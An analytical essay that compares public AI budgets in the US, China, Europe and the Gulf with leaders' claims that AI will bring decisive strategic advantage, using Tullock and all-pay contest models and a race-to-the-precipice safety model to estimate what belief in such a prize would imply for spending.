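# Government AI spending compared with claims that AI will bring decisive advantage

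## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and how is state spending on AI counted?

Governments pay for artificial intelligence (AI) through research grants, military contracts, shares in chip makers and subsidies for data centres. Some of their leaders describe AI as a contest whose winner will determine the world order. US President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", as Innocent (2026) reported in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*. Most public AI budgets look small for a contest with such stakes. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private US investment in AI in 2025 alone.

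Politicians who say AI will bring a decisive advantage may not mean it, or budget figures may miss most of the public money spent on AI. To tell, we need to know what the advantage would consist of and what counts as public spending on AI, but speakers tend to leave both vague.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as a system that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes all cognitive domains and also requires the ability to pursue complex goals unaided over long periods. Because definitions differ, people can agree about what current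 systems do but disagree about whether AGI exists. Rendall and colleagues note that a few experts think it already does.

Section 1535 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

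Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also warns that this term has no agreed definition, though most writers use one close to this. In the same UN speech, Trump said that US government documents would write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). If agencies comply, a budget line for "super intelligence" could pay for a fraud-detection program at the Treasury, whereas claims about world dominance use the term in its older, narrower sense.

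The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he used it for a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough to make "complete world domination" possible. A state could hold such an advantage without ever using it. The definition also leaves open how long the advantage lasts, and later writers have tightened it on that point. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder can get its way across all levers of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. In what follows, the term means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, perhaps permanently.

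*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out why some people expect AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage. They expect AI systems to take over most AI research at some point. Progress would then depend mainly on how good one's existing AI is at research, so whoever was slightly ahead would pull further ahead, and a lead of months would become one that nobody could close. The leader would use this lead to develop weapons and defences that rivals could not match, such as disabling cyberattacks, vast drone swarms or working missile shields. It would then use them, or threaten to use them, to shut down every other AI programme.

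Even if superintelligence arrives soon, it may not let anyone rule the world. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two conditions for what they call a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability has to be too fast for rivals to match or interfere with in time, and the winner has to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second condition is harder to believe, because a state that can destroy 95% of an enemy's warheads is still deterred if the remaining 5% would burn its cities. Patell and Guest accordingly say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that an AI could attack.

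### Three things that "winning AI" can mean

A country might win at AI by leading the market. Its firms would sell the best models and chips, other countries would build on its technology, and its economy and influence would grow. These benefits are valuable, but countries also seek them from industries such as aircraft and pharmaceuticals.

Much official talk of "dominance" roughly means a broad lead over other countries, not a decisive strategic advantage. Trump's January 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States to "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The AI Action Plan, released six months later, also describes a race for global dominance. In a passage quoted by Arbel and Tokson, it argues that the country with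 the largest AI ecosystem will set standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This doesn't imply that the losing country would be permanently defeated. It is consistent with what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, on which AI takes over many human tasks but gives no state a weapon that beats all others.

Whoever builds the most advanced system need not become the market leader. Katzke and Futerman observe that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by inventing it first. For this reason Wang, a sceptic of decisive strategic advantage quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which for the United States means more electricity, a revived manufacturing base and companies that know how to use the technology. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the US rivalry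 with China into five races, of which the race to AGI is only one.

A temporary military edge is a different kind of advantage, in which AI gives one side better targeting, faster planning or stronger cyberattacks for some years, until the other side catches up. Arbel and Tokson think the other side would catch up quickly, because AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those leads rest on factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than an idea. A temporary edge might therefore last anywhere from four months to decades.

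Permanent dominance is the claim that the winner can subordinate every rival for good. Only this claim involves a decisive prize, meaning the value that a government places on gaining a decisive strategic advantage or denying one to a rival. The difference matters because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, a race needs a finishing line. There is no "GDP race", since a country that falls behind can grow faster the next year. If AI is like GDP, losing would harm a country, but not permanently.

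The line between a temporary lead and permanent dominance is blurry, because a country with a two-year lead could use those two years to make it permanent. According to Arbel and Tokson, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force lasting submission. They consider all of these options monstrous, and most officials would presumably agree. But even a government that doesn't want dominance may fear that someone else does, and Patell and Guest argue that this fear could grow even while it remains very doubtful that such dominance is technically possible.

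Trump's slogan fits all three readings. At the UN he went on to say that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", which is an economic comparison. A week earlier, a reporter had asked him whether the industry should slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports his answer that America should stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He gave this as a reason to win but did not explain what winning meant. Others have been more specific, including the congressional commission that in 2024 proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

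How one defines "decisive strategic advantage" affects how one judges a budget. In the contest models that economists use, where rivals spend to raise their chances of winning, a bigger prize generally justifies more spending. A few billion dollars a year could be a sensible amount to spend if the prize is market leadership, but strangely small if it is permanent rule of the world.

### Counting the money

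In the US, the president requests public money, Congress appropriates it, agencies sign contracts and award grants that oblige the government to pay (an obligation), and the Treasury pays out (an outlay). These stages can be years apart, and the sums can differ at each one.

Official tables mix different stages of the budget process. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research in networking and information technology, lists non-defence AI research at $3.12 billion for fiscal year 2023 (actual), $2.98 billion for 2024 (enacted by Congress) and $3.32 billion for 2025 (requested by the president). The apparent dip in 2024 and 11% rise in 2025 therefore come from comparing different kinds of figures. This matters when inferring beliefs from budgets, because a request is evidence about the White House, which risks little by asking, while an appropriation is evidence about Congress.

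Contract figures can also mislead, because many announcements give the most that an agency may spend. The Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million, as Patell and Guest note, but the Pentagon could spend far less. Stanford HAI presents US and European figures separately because its US data record obligations, the money agencies have committed, while European records often give only contract ceilings. The totals of $3.7 billion for European AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 and $3.9 billion for American ones therefore don't show that the two sides spend about the same. They also exclude $15.9 billion of American grants, for which no systematic European data exist.

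US budgets also divide money by the kind of law that provides it. Discretionary money comes from the yearly appropriations acts. Mandatory money comes from other laws, which can include a one-off budget bill passed under a procedure called reconciliation. If an agency requests half of a programme's money through such a bill and the bill fails, the programme loses that half of the requested money.

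The $20.4 billion in US public awards cited earlier covers twelve years, while the private investment figure covers only one. Comparing them directly makes private investment look fourteen times as large, which understates the gap. US public awards for 2024 alone came to about $5.9 billion, and private investment the following year was nearly fifty times that.

Investments by state funds should be counted separately from other spending. A Chinese guidance fund takes stakes in firms and is meant to attract other capital. A sovereign wealth fund, such as those of the Gulf states, invests state money to earn a return. When such a fund puts $10 billion into a data-centre company, it receives shares that should be worth about $10 billion. The state has put the money at risk and may have steered an industry, but it has not given the money up as it would with a research grant. A government might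 invest this way because it believes AI will bring a decisive advantage, or equally because it thinks the shares are underpriced.

The headline figures for programmes that promise to "mobilise" investment are hard to count as state spending because they include private money that the government hopes to attract. Any such money belongs to companies, which spend it for their own reasons. If they would have invested it anyway, the programme has not increased private investment.

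Published military figures, by contrast, are a minimum, because public procurement records leave out classified contracts. A government that took the prospect of permanent dominance seriously would also have good reason to hide its effort. Outsiders can't tell how much spending is missing, and it would be a mistake to assume whatever amount suits a theory. Some of the planning will be public. The Pentagon's AGI committee has to work out broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. AGORA's text of the law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the report but allows a classified annex.

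The hardest part of the count may be deciding what qualifies as AI. The law that created the Pentagon committee takes its definition from the defence act for 2019, which contains five definitions, partly for budgetary purposes, according to Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. Outside defence, only $1.95 billion of NITRD's $3.32 billion request for 2025 is for research whose main subject is AI. The rest is for work in areas such as robots, data management and cybersecurity that also involves AI. Even spending that is clearly on AI may have nothing to do with a race. In Stanford HAI's count, grants make up most US public AI spending, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, supplies roughly 40% of them. The Pentagon leads in contracts, but its contracts in 2024 came to only about $600 million.

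An invented case shows how much these distinctions can matter together. A government announces a 100 billion AI programme, to run for five years.

| Step | Billions left |
|---|---|
| Headline | 100 |
| Take away 60 of private investment that the government hopes to attract | 40 |
| Take away 15 that a state fund will spend on shares | 25 |
| Take away 10 of older research and chip schemes under a new name | 15 |
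| Divide by five years to get the yearly request | 3 |
| The legislature grants somewhat less | 2.5 |
| Agencies pay out what they can in the first year | 1 |

Nobody has lied about these figures, and several of the subtractions are open to dispute. The shares cost money and the older schemes do pay for AI, so including both raises the request from 3 billion a year to 8 billion. But there is no good case for treating the 100 billion as public money or as a yearly sum.

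The 3 billion may also be too low, because the table would leave out any spending on a secret military model, any taxes waived on data centres, and the value of approving a power plant in months instead of the usual years.

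## Who says AI will bring lasting dominance, and what have they asked governments to spend?

People who predict that AI will decide who rules the world seldom say how much a government should spend to win. Most of the detailed spending proposals come from people who make more modest claims about research, industry and staying ahead of China. The table lists the main statements by date, with the meaning of "winning" that best fits each.

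| Speaker and date | Money named | Meaning of winning |
|---|---|---|
| China's State Council, July 2017 | None, only a target size for the AI industry | Market leadership |
| Vladimir Putin, September 2017 | None | Permanent dominance, if taken literally |
| Saudi Arabia's AI strategy, October 2020 | About $20 billion of investment to attract | A place among the leading AI countries |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | $40 billion a year by 2026 | Market leadership and a military edge |
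| Four US senators, May 2024 | At least $32 billion a year, and perhaps as much again for defence | Market leadership |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | "Trillions", as a forecast | Permanent dominance |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | None | Permanent dominance, according to one commissioner |
| Ursula von der Leyen, February 2025 | €200 billion of mobilised investment | Market leadership |
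| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | Market leadership with military benefits |
| Donald Trump, September 2026 | None | Unclear |

Putin's statement is the best known of these and one of the vaguest. At a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year, he told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. In a less quoted part of his answer, he said that a monopoly on AI would be "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Putin*. His offer to share suggests that he either didn't expect AI to make anyone ruler of the world or expected Russia to be behind.

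### The $32 billion targets

In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. When the commission published its final report in March 2021, Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America "must win the AI competition" with China.

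They worried about America's military edge, fearing that rivals would use AI weapons and wear away its long-standing technological advantage, but they did not expect the winner to rule anyone. They also thought AI was spreading so fast that criminals and terrorists, as well as superpowers, would soon have it, which is close to the opposite of a decisive strategic advantage. Their precedent for heavy spending was the interstate highway system rather than the atomic bomb, and they priced the highways at $96 billion in 2021 money.

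The commission's largest request for AI was for non-defence research. NSCAI's chapter *Accelerating AI Innovation* asks Congress to double this funding every year, from a baseline of about $1 billion in fiscal 2020, until it reaches $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The money would go to the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the standards agency NIST and a new National Technology Foundation. "Toward more general AI" is one of the chapter's eleven priority research areas, which also include testing AI systems, protecting privacy and helping people work with machines, so even the full amount would not have been a budget for building AGI.

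The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, as Peterson (2021) reported in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*. The two targets add up to the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". They foresaw "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years", but that included cloud computing, secure digital infrastructure and smart cities as well as research.

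According to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, the $32 billion mirrors federal spending on biomedical research. It does not seem to come from any estimate of what beating China would be worth. On this reasoning, AI deserves about as much public research money as medicine. That would be a big increase, but the US already spends on this scale on biomedical research, which nobody expects to bring global dominance.

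On 15 May 2024, after the commission had ended, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators published a roadmap for AI policy that repeated its spending figure. The goal, as quoted by MeriTalk, was to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. The roadmap used "innovation" broadly. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the money was also meant for unfunded parts of a 2022 law on chips and science and a backlog of building maintenance at NIST. Schumer said that defence would need a sum "probably about as large", which would bring the total to more than $60 billion a year.

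Schumer wanted Congress to vote the money as an emergency measure "to cement America's dominance in AI", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). Mike Rounds, one of the two Republicans in the group, said the spending would pay dividends to taxpayers and that China was spending "probably about 10 times more than we do". These are arguments for keeping a lead in an important industry. The roadmap goes further by calling for a framework for deciding when an AI system is so powerful that the government should classify it, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear weapons data. Such a rule would make sense if a single model could shift the balance of power.

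Congress never came close to the commission's target. Ambrose reports that non-defence AI research reached about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, of which only about $1.8 billion was for work with AI at its core. The commission's schedule called for $16 billion in fiscal 2025. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the actual figure at roughly $3.3 billion, though that matches the amount NITRD lists as the president's request.

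### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

A few weeks after the Senate roadmap, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that April, made a much larger claim in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He considered AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and expected superintelligence soon after, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He also founded an investment fund for AGI, which gave him a financial stake in the forecast.

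In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that a country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of a billion brilliant scientists, and robot factories that could multiply rapidly and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Within years, he thought, every other military would be "hopelessly outclassed". He expected this advantage to hold "even against nuclear deterrents", because the leader could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used. That would be a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, but it depends on destroying those forces first, the step sceptics find hardest to believe.

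In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge, that the leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress "will appropriate trillions for chips and power". This was a forecast rather than a budget request, but he also wanted the United States to compete hard, partly because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would do nothing while the United States built the AI, and that a US government that won the race would care about safety. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about governments, and notes that Washington has loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten security.

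In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to ..." AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. All twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and provide "associated funding". It also recommended that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority class for government orders, so that suppliers fill those orders before other customers' orders. The commission did not specify an amount of funding. Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a programme matching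 the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would cost about $100 billion a year today. The largest earlier detailed request, NSCAI's $40 billion, was less than half of that.

The commission also leaves unclear what the programme was supposed to build. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second, which is closer to superintelligence.

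The recommendation's stated goal is "U.S. AGI leadership", which could mean any of the three kinds of winning. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, was more definite when advising Congress on what to fund. He said at a hearing that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Calling the disadvantage perpetual makes this a claim about permanent dominance.

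Chessen and Martell supported a huge national effort on AI, but they wanted it modelled on the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian, rather than on the Manhattan Project. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen was a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They called the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided, and expected AGI to behave like a general-purpose technology, whose benefits go to the country that uses it most widely. They noted that Apollo took about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project. If their version would cost about as much, a government spending $100 billion a year might believe AI will bring a decisive advantage, or it might just want AI in every school and factory.

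Others doubted that rivals would let such a project finish. In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had changed his mind since 2021, when he was comparing AI to motorways. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a summary of their argument in TIME, warns that a nation about to gain superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power". If they are right, announcing a Manhattan Project for AI would invite that sabotage.

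### Is China racing to AGI?

The case for a crash programme would be much stronger if China already had one. Jacob Helberg, another of the commissioners, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". The report doesn't support his claim. In its 793 pages, AGI appears only in the passages that recommend an American race. On technology in general, it calls the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by field, in a passage quoted by The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Its executive summary does accuse Beijing of seeking "global dominance in key sectors", but these include batteries, aviation and robotics as well as AI, and the method it describes, subsidised manufacturing for export, is a way to win markets.

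In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it "far from clear" that the United States and China were in a race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance comes "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which would benefit from the contracts and lighter regulation.

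This evidence is limited because a secret programme would not show up in speeches, and the commission could put what it learned from classified briefings in a classified annex. Chinese companies may also want AGI even if their government does not prioritise it. DeepSeek, for example, has openly said that AGI is its aim.

The commissioners' best defence is the risk of being surprised by China, which does not depend on what China is doing now. In an interview in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is. He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, said he would worry more about being complacent while China surged ahead than about light regulation. DeepSeek's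 release of a strong reasoning model two weeks earlier had made both points look timely.

This is an argument for insurance. If the loss would be permanent and the warning might come too late, it can make sense to start before there is proof. But this argument supports a different conclusion from Helberg's, and it applies equally to China. A Chinese official could read the commission's recommendation and decide that China should assume the worst about America. That official would have more evidence than Kuiken did, because the Americans had put their plan in writing.

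### What Congress did with the recommendation

Congress did not create the programme, but in December 2025 it passed the law requiring the Pentagon's AGI committee, a panel of top officials, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). AGORA notes that the committee had to exist by April 2026 and meet every quarter. Its tasks include assessing how far adversaries have got towards AGI, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by the advocacy group ARI.

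Members of Congress were still asking for that information in 2026. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists proposals for the next defence bill. One would add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military, and another would make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. Congress's advisers had recommended a race in 2024, and a year later Congress ordered a study of whether another country was racing. Such a study is sensible and costs very little.

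When Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, he compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission is a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, but it does not aim to acquire AGI.

### The White House, from "dominance" to "superintelligence"

Official American language about AI has become more dramatic but no more precise. Trump's January 2025 order referred to "global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with his statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On its own, that wording suggests permanence, though the plan is mostly about exports, data centres, standards and adoption. It also includes a promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", a phrase that Rendall and colleagues single out. The plan sets no overall budget, and government's main role under it is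 to interfere less.

By September 2026 President Trump was talking about superintelligence at the United Nations and writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Rendall and colleagues also quote his assurance that America is ahead of China and everybody else, and will stay ahead. The slogan alone might justify almost any expense, but it justifies much less when combined with the assurance, because a country that is already winning has no obvious need for a crash programme. Trump named no sum for Congress to spend.

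### Beijing, Brussels and the Gulf

China's leaders want to be first in AI. In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. The plan measures success in research, applications and industrial output, and also aims for a fuller set of laws and ethical rules for AI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. He has also presented AI as a shared problem, and called for more dialogue and cooperation when he met President Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024. In these statements, neither Xi nor the State Council claims that the leader in AI will rule everyone else. Some people in Beijing may still believe this, since the Chinese government has little reason to announce a plan that would frighten its neighbours.

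European leaders talk about catching up. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, rejected the idea that Europe was too late, saying that "global leadership is still up for grabs". She announced an effort to mobilise €200 billion of investment, including private money. She wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents", which would mean sharing the lead rather than holding a decisive strategic advantage.

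The Gulf states' goals are more modest still. The United Arab Emirates' national strategy aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031, through better public services and new industries. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aimed to attract about $20 billion of investment and to rank among the top fifteen countries in AI by 2030, a rank that would have no value if AI brought permanent dominance to whoever came first.

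## How much would a government spend if it believed in such a prize?

The people who named sums, from NSCAI's $40 billion a year to Aschenbrenner's trillions, don't seem to have based them on the value of winning. In contest models, each rival keeps spending until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of extra chance of winning. So if we know how much a government values the prize, we can estimate how much it should spend.

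### Two equal rivals

The standard model goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied people competing for political favours such as monopoly rights. In a Tullock contest, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one state spends $30 billion and another spends $10 billion, the bigger spender has a 75% chance of winning, and neither gets its money back. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón uses the same framework for parties buying advertisements, litigants hiring lawyers and states raising armies.

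Suppose two states both value the prize at V and both spend x. One more dollar then raises a state's chance of winning by 1/(4x), which is worth V/(4x) to it. The state should spend more if this is above a dollar and less if it is below. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither state can gain by changing its budget alone, V/(4x) = 1, so each spends x = V/4.

With n equal rivals, the same reasoning gives

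x = (n − 1)V/n²

With three rivals, each spends 2V/9, and with five, each spends 4V/25. As the number of rivals grows, each spends less but their total spending rises, from half the value of the prize with two rivals to two thirds with three and almost all of it with a large number.

Much of this spending is wasteful from the rivals' point of view. If the prize is worth 100, two states spend 25 each and have even odds. They would have the same odds if they spent 1 each, and would save 48 in total. But if one state spent only 1, the other's best reply would be to spend 9, which would give it a 90% chance of winning.

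### From belief to a budget

A government can't be sure that a decisive prize exists. Let W be what a decisive strategic advantage would be worth if it were possible, and let p be the probability the government thinks there is that it's possible. Then V = pW. W includes the value of denying the advantage to a rival, so even a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone may set W very high.

Suppose W is $50 trillion, which is less than two years of US output, and p is 1%. Then V is $500 billion, and a government with one equal rival should spend a quarter of that, or $125 billion. If p is 10%, it should spend $1.25 trillion. A government that spends only $20 billion in total is acting as if V were $80 billion, which implies a p of 0.16%.

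The $50 trillion figure is invented, and arguably low for permanent rule of the world. A higher W makes small budgets look even stranger. If W is $500 trillion, a $20 billion effort implies a p of 0.016%.

A sceptic could easily arrive at a p of about 1%. Someone who accepts Katzke and Futerman's two conditions might put 30% on superintelligence arriving soon enough to matter, 20% on a jump too fast for rivals to match if it does, and 15% on the winner then defeating nuclear deterrence. Multiplying these gives 0.9%. This person thinks each step is unlikely but should still want to spend over $100 billion.

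### When one side cares more

The V/4 rule assumes that the rival is equally keen. If the two sides value the prize at V₁ and V₂, Corchón's general formula has the first side spend

x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

With V₁ = 100 and V₂ = 10, the side that values the prize more spends 8.3, its rival spends 0.83, and it wins 91% of the time. If both valued the prize at 100, each would spend 25. So a government that fully believes in the prize should spend two thirds less if it thinks its rival values the prize at only 10. An outsider who saw it spend 8.3, and assumed both sides valued the prize equally, would conclude that it valued the prize at 33.

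This could excuse a small American budget. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and US officials who privately agree can believe in the prize and still spend little. Officials who say that China is racing, as Helberg did, can't use this excuse.

A state also spends less against a rival that values the prize much more than it does, because it would probably lose anyway. A state that values the prize at 10 spends 2.5 against a rival that also values it at 10, but only 0.83 against one that values it at 100.

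With three or more rivals, some may sensibly spend nothing. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) work out which ones in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* by dividing each rival's cost per unit of effort by the value it places on the prize. In a three-way contest, a rival stays out if its ratio is at least the sum of the other two. Suppose the United States and China have the same costs and both value the prize at 100. A third country with those costs would compete only if it valued the prize at more than 50. If it had to pay double for its chips and electricity, it would need to value the prize at more than 100. European and Gulf leaders might therefore believe all of American officials' claims about superintelligence and still decide not to compete for it.

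### When companies are already spending

Suppose that companies on a government's side will spend y whatever the government does, because they expect profits. If private and public money are equally useful, the government cares only about its side's total. It still wants that total to be x, so it adds

max(0, x − y)

The government therefore spends only what is needed to bring the total up to x. If x is $125 billion and companies spend $50 billion, the government adds $75 billion. If companies spend $200 billion, it adds nothing, and its rival, now facing $200 billion instead of $125 billion, cuts its own total slightly, to $116 billion.

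This top-up rule draws on research into contests between groups, including *Effort Levels in Contests* (Baik, 1993). If a group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts, only the member who values the prize most spends anything. Once that member has spent as much as it thinks worthwhile, no other member thinks another dollar is worth spending. Lee and Song call this an "extreme free riding problem" in *Optimal Group Contest*.

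Applied strictly, Baik's result implies that governments would pay for everything, since a government presumably values world dominance more than any company does. Companies spend anyway because they are also competing for customers, so the top-up rule treats their spending as fixed. Baik's result applies more directly to allies. A European government that would be content with an American victory can leave the spending to the United States, however much it values that victory.

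People free ride less than the theory predicts. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, ran an experiment in which each group had one member who valued the prize highly and two who valued it less. When a group's effort was the sum of its members' efforts, all three members spent significantly more than predicted. Governments may likewise add money even when their companies are already spending enough.

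Only part of private spending helps a country towards a decisive advantage, because much of it pays for serving customers. If only 40 cents of each dollar helps, the companies' $200 billion counts as $80 billion, and the government should add $45 billion. US private investment in AI is large enough that whether the government should add anything could depend on this discount.

Some members of a group may even want their own side to lose. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, study groups whose members can sabotage their own side. In one type of equilibrium, the only active member of each group is the one whom winning would hurt most. Similarly, a government that believes in the prize might spend less than it would like because some voters expect AI to take their jobs.

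### Winner-takes-all contests and giving up

In a Tullock contest, a state that spends slightly less than its rival has a slightly lower chance of winning. In an all-pay contest, the higher spender wins for certain, and the loser still pays. The all-pay contest may be a better model of a race in which being a week ahead is enough to win.

In an all-pay contest, each side has to keep its budget unpredictable, because if a state were sure to spend 40, its rival would either spend 41 or give up. A 2010 set of notes on Konrad's *Strategy in Contests* gives the average amounts. If one side values the prize at V₁ and the other at a lower or equal V₂, the first spends V₂/2 on average and the second spends V₂²/(2V₁). If both value the prize at 100, each spends an average of 50, twice as much as in a Tullock contest. If they value it at 100 and 10, the averages fall to 5 and 0.5. In the second case,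 the weaker side spends nothing nine times out of ten, so a budget of zero doesn't prove that a government sees no value in the prize.

Rivals who can watch each other's progress may give up partway. In a survey of contest experiments, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014) describe a 1983 patent-race model in which the laggard stops investing once the leader is far enough ahead. One experiment they cite, by Silipo, found such discouragement among pairs of players who didn't cooperate, though many pairs did cooperate, mostly when they started level. A government that believes it has already lost may therefore spend little, even if it considers the prize enormous.

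Rivals in a long contest don't necessarily put in effort worth the full value of the prize either. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) derives an upper limit on total effort when rivals fight a series of battles. If equal effort gives even odds in each battle, the total effort in a best-of-three contest is worth at most three quarters of the prize.

### Paying for speed with safety

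A government can also race without spending money, by accepting less safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in capability and each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

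If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ is the range of possible capabilities, so capability matters more when μ is large. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams run an 80% risk. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, their risk rises to 67%. If they don't know any capabilities, including their own, and their enmity is halved, the risk falls to zero.

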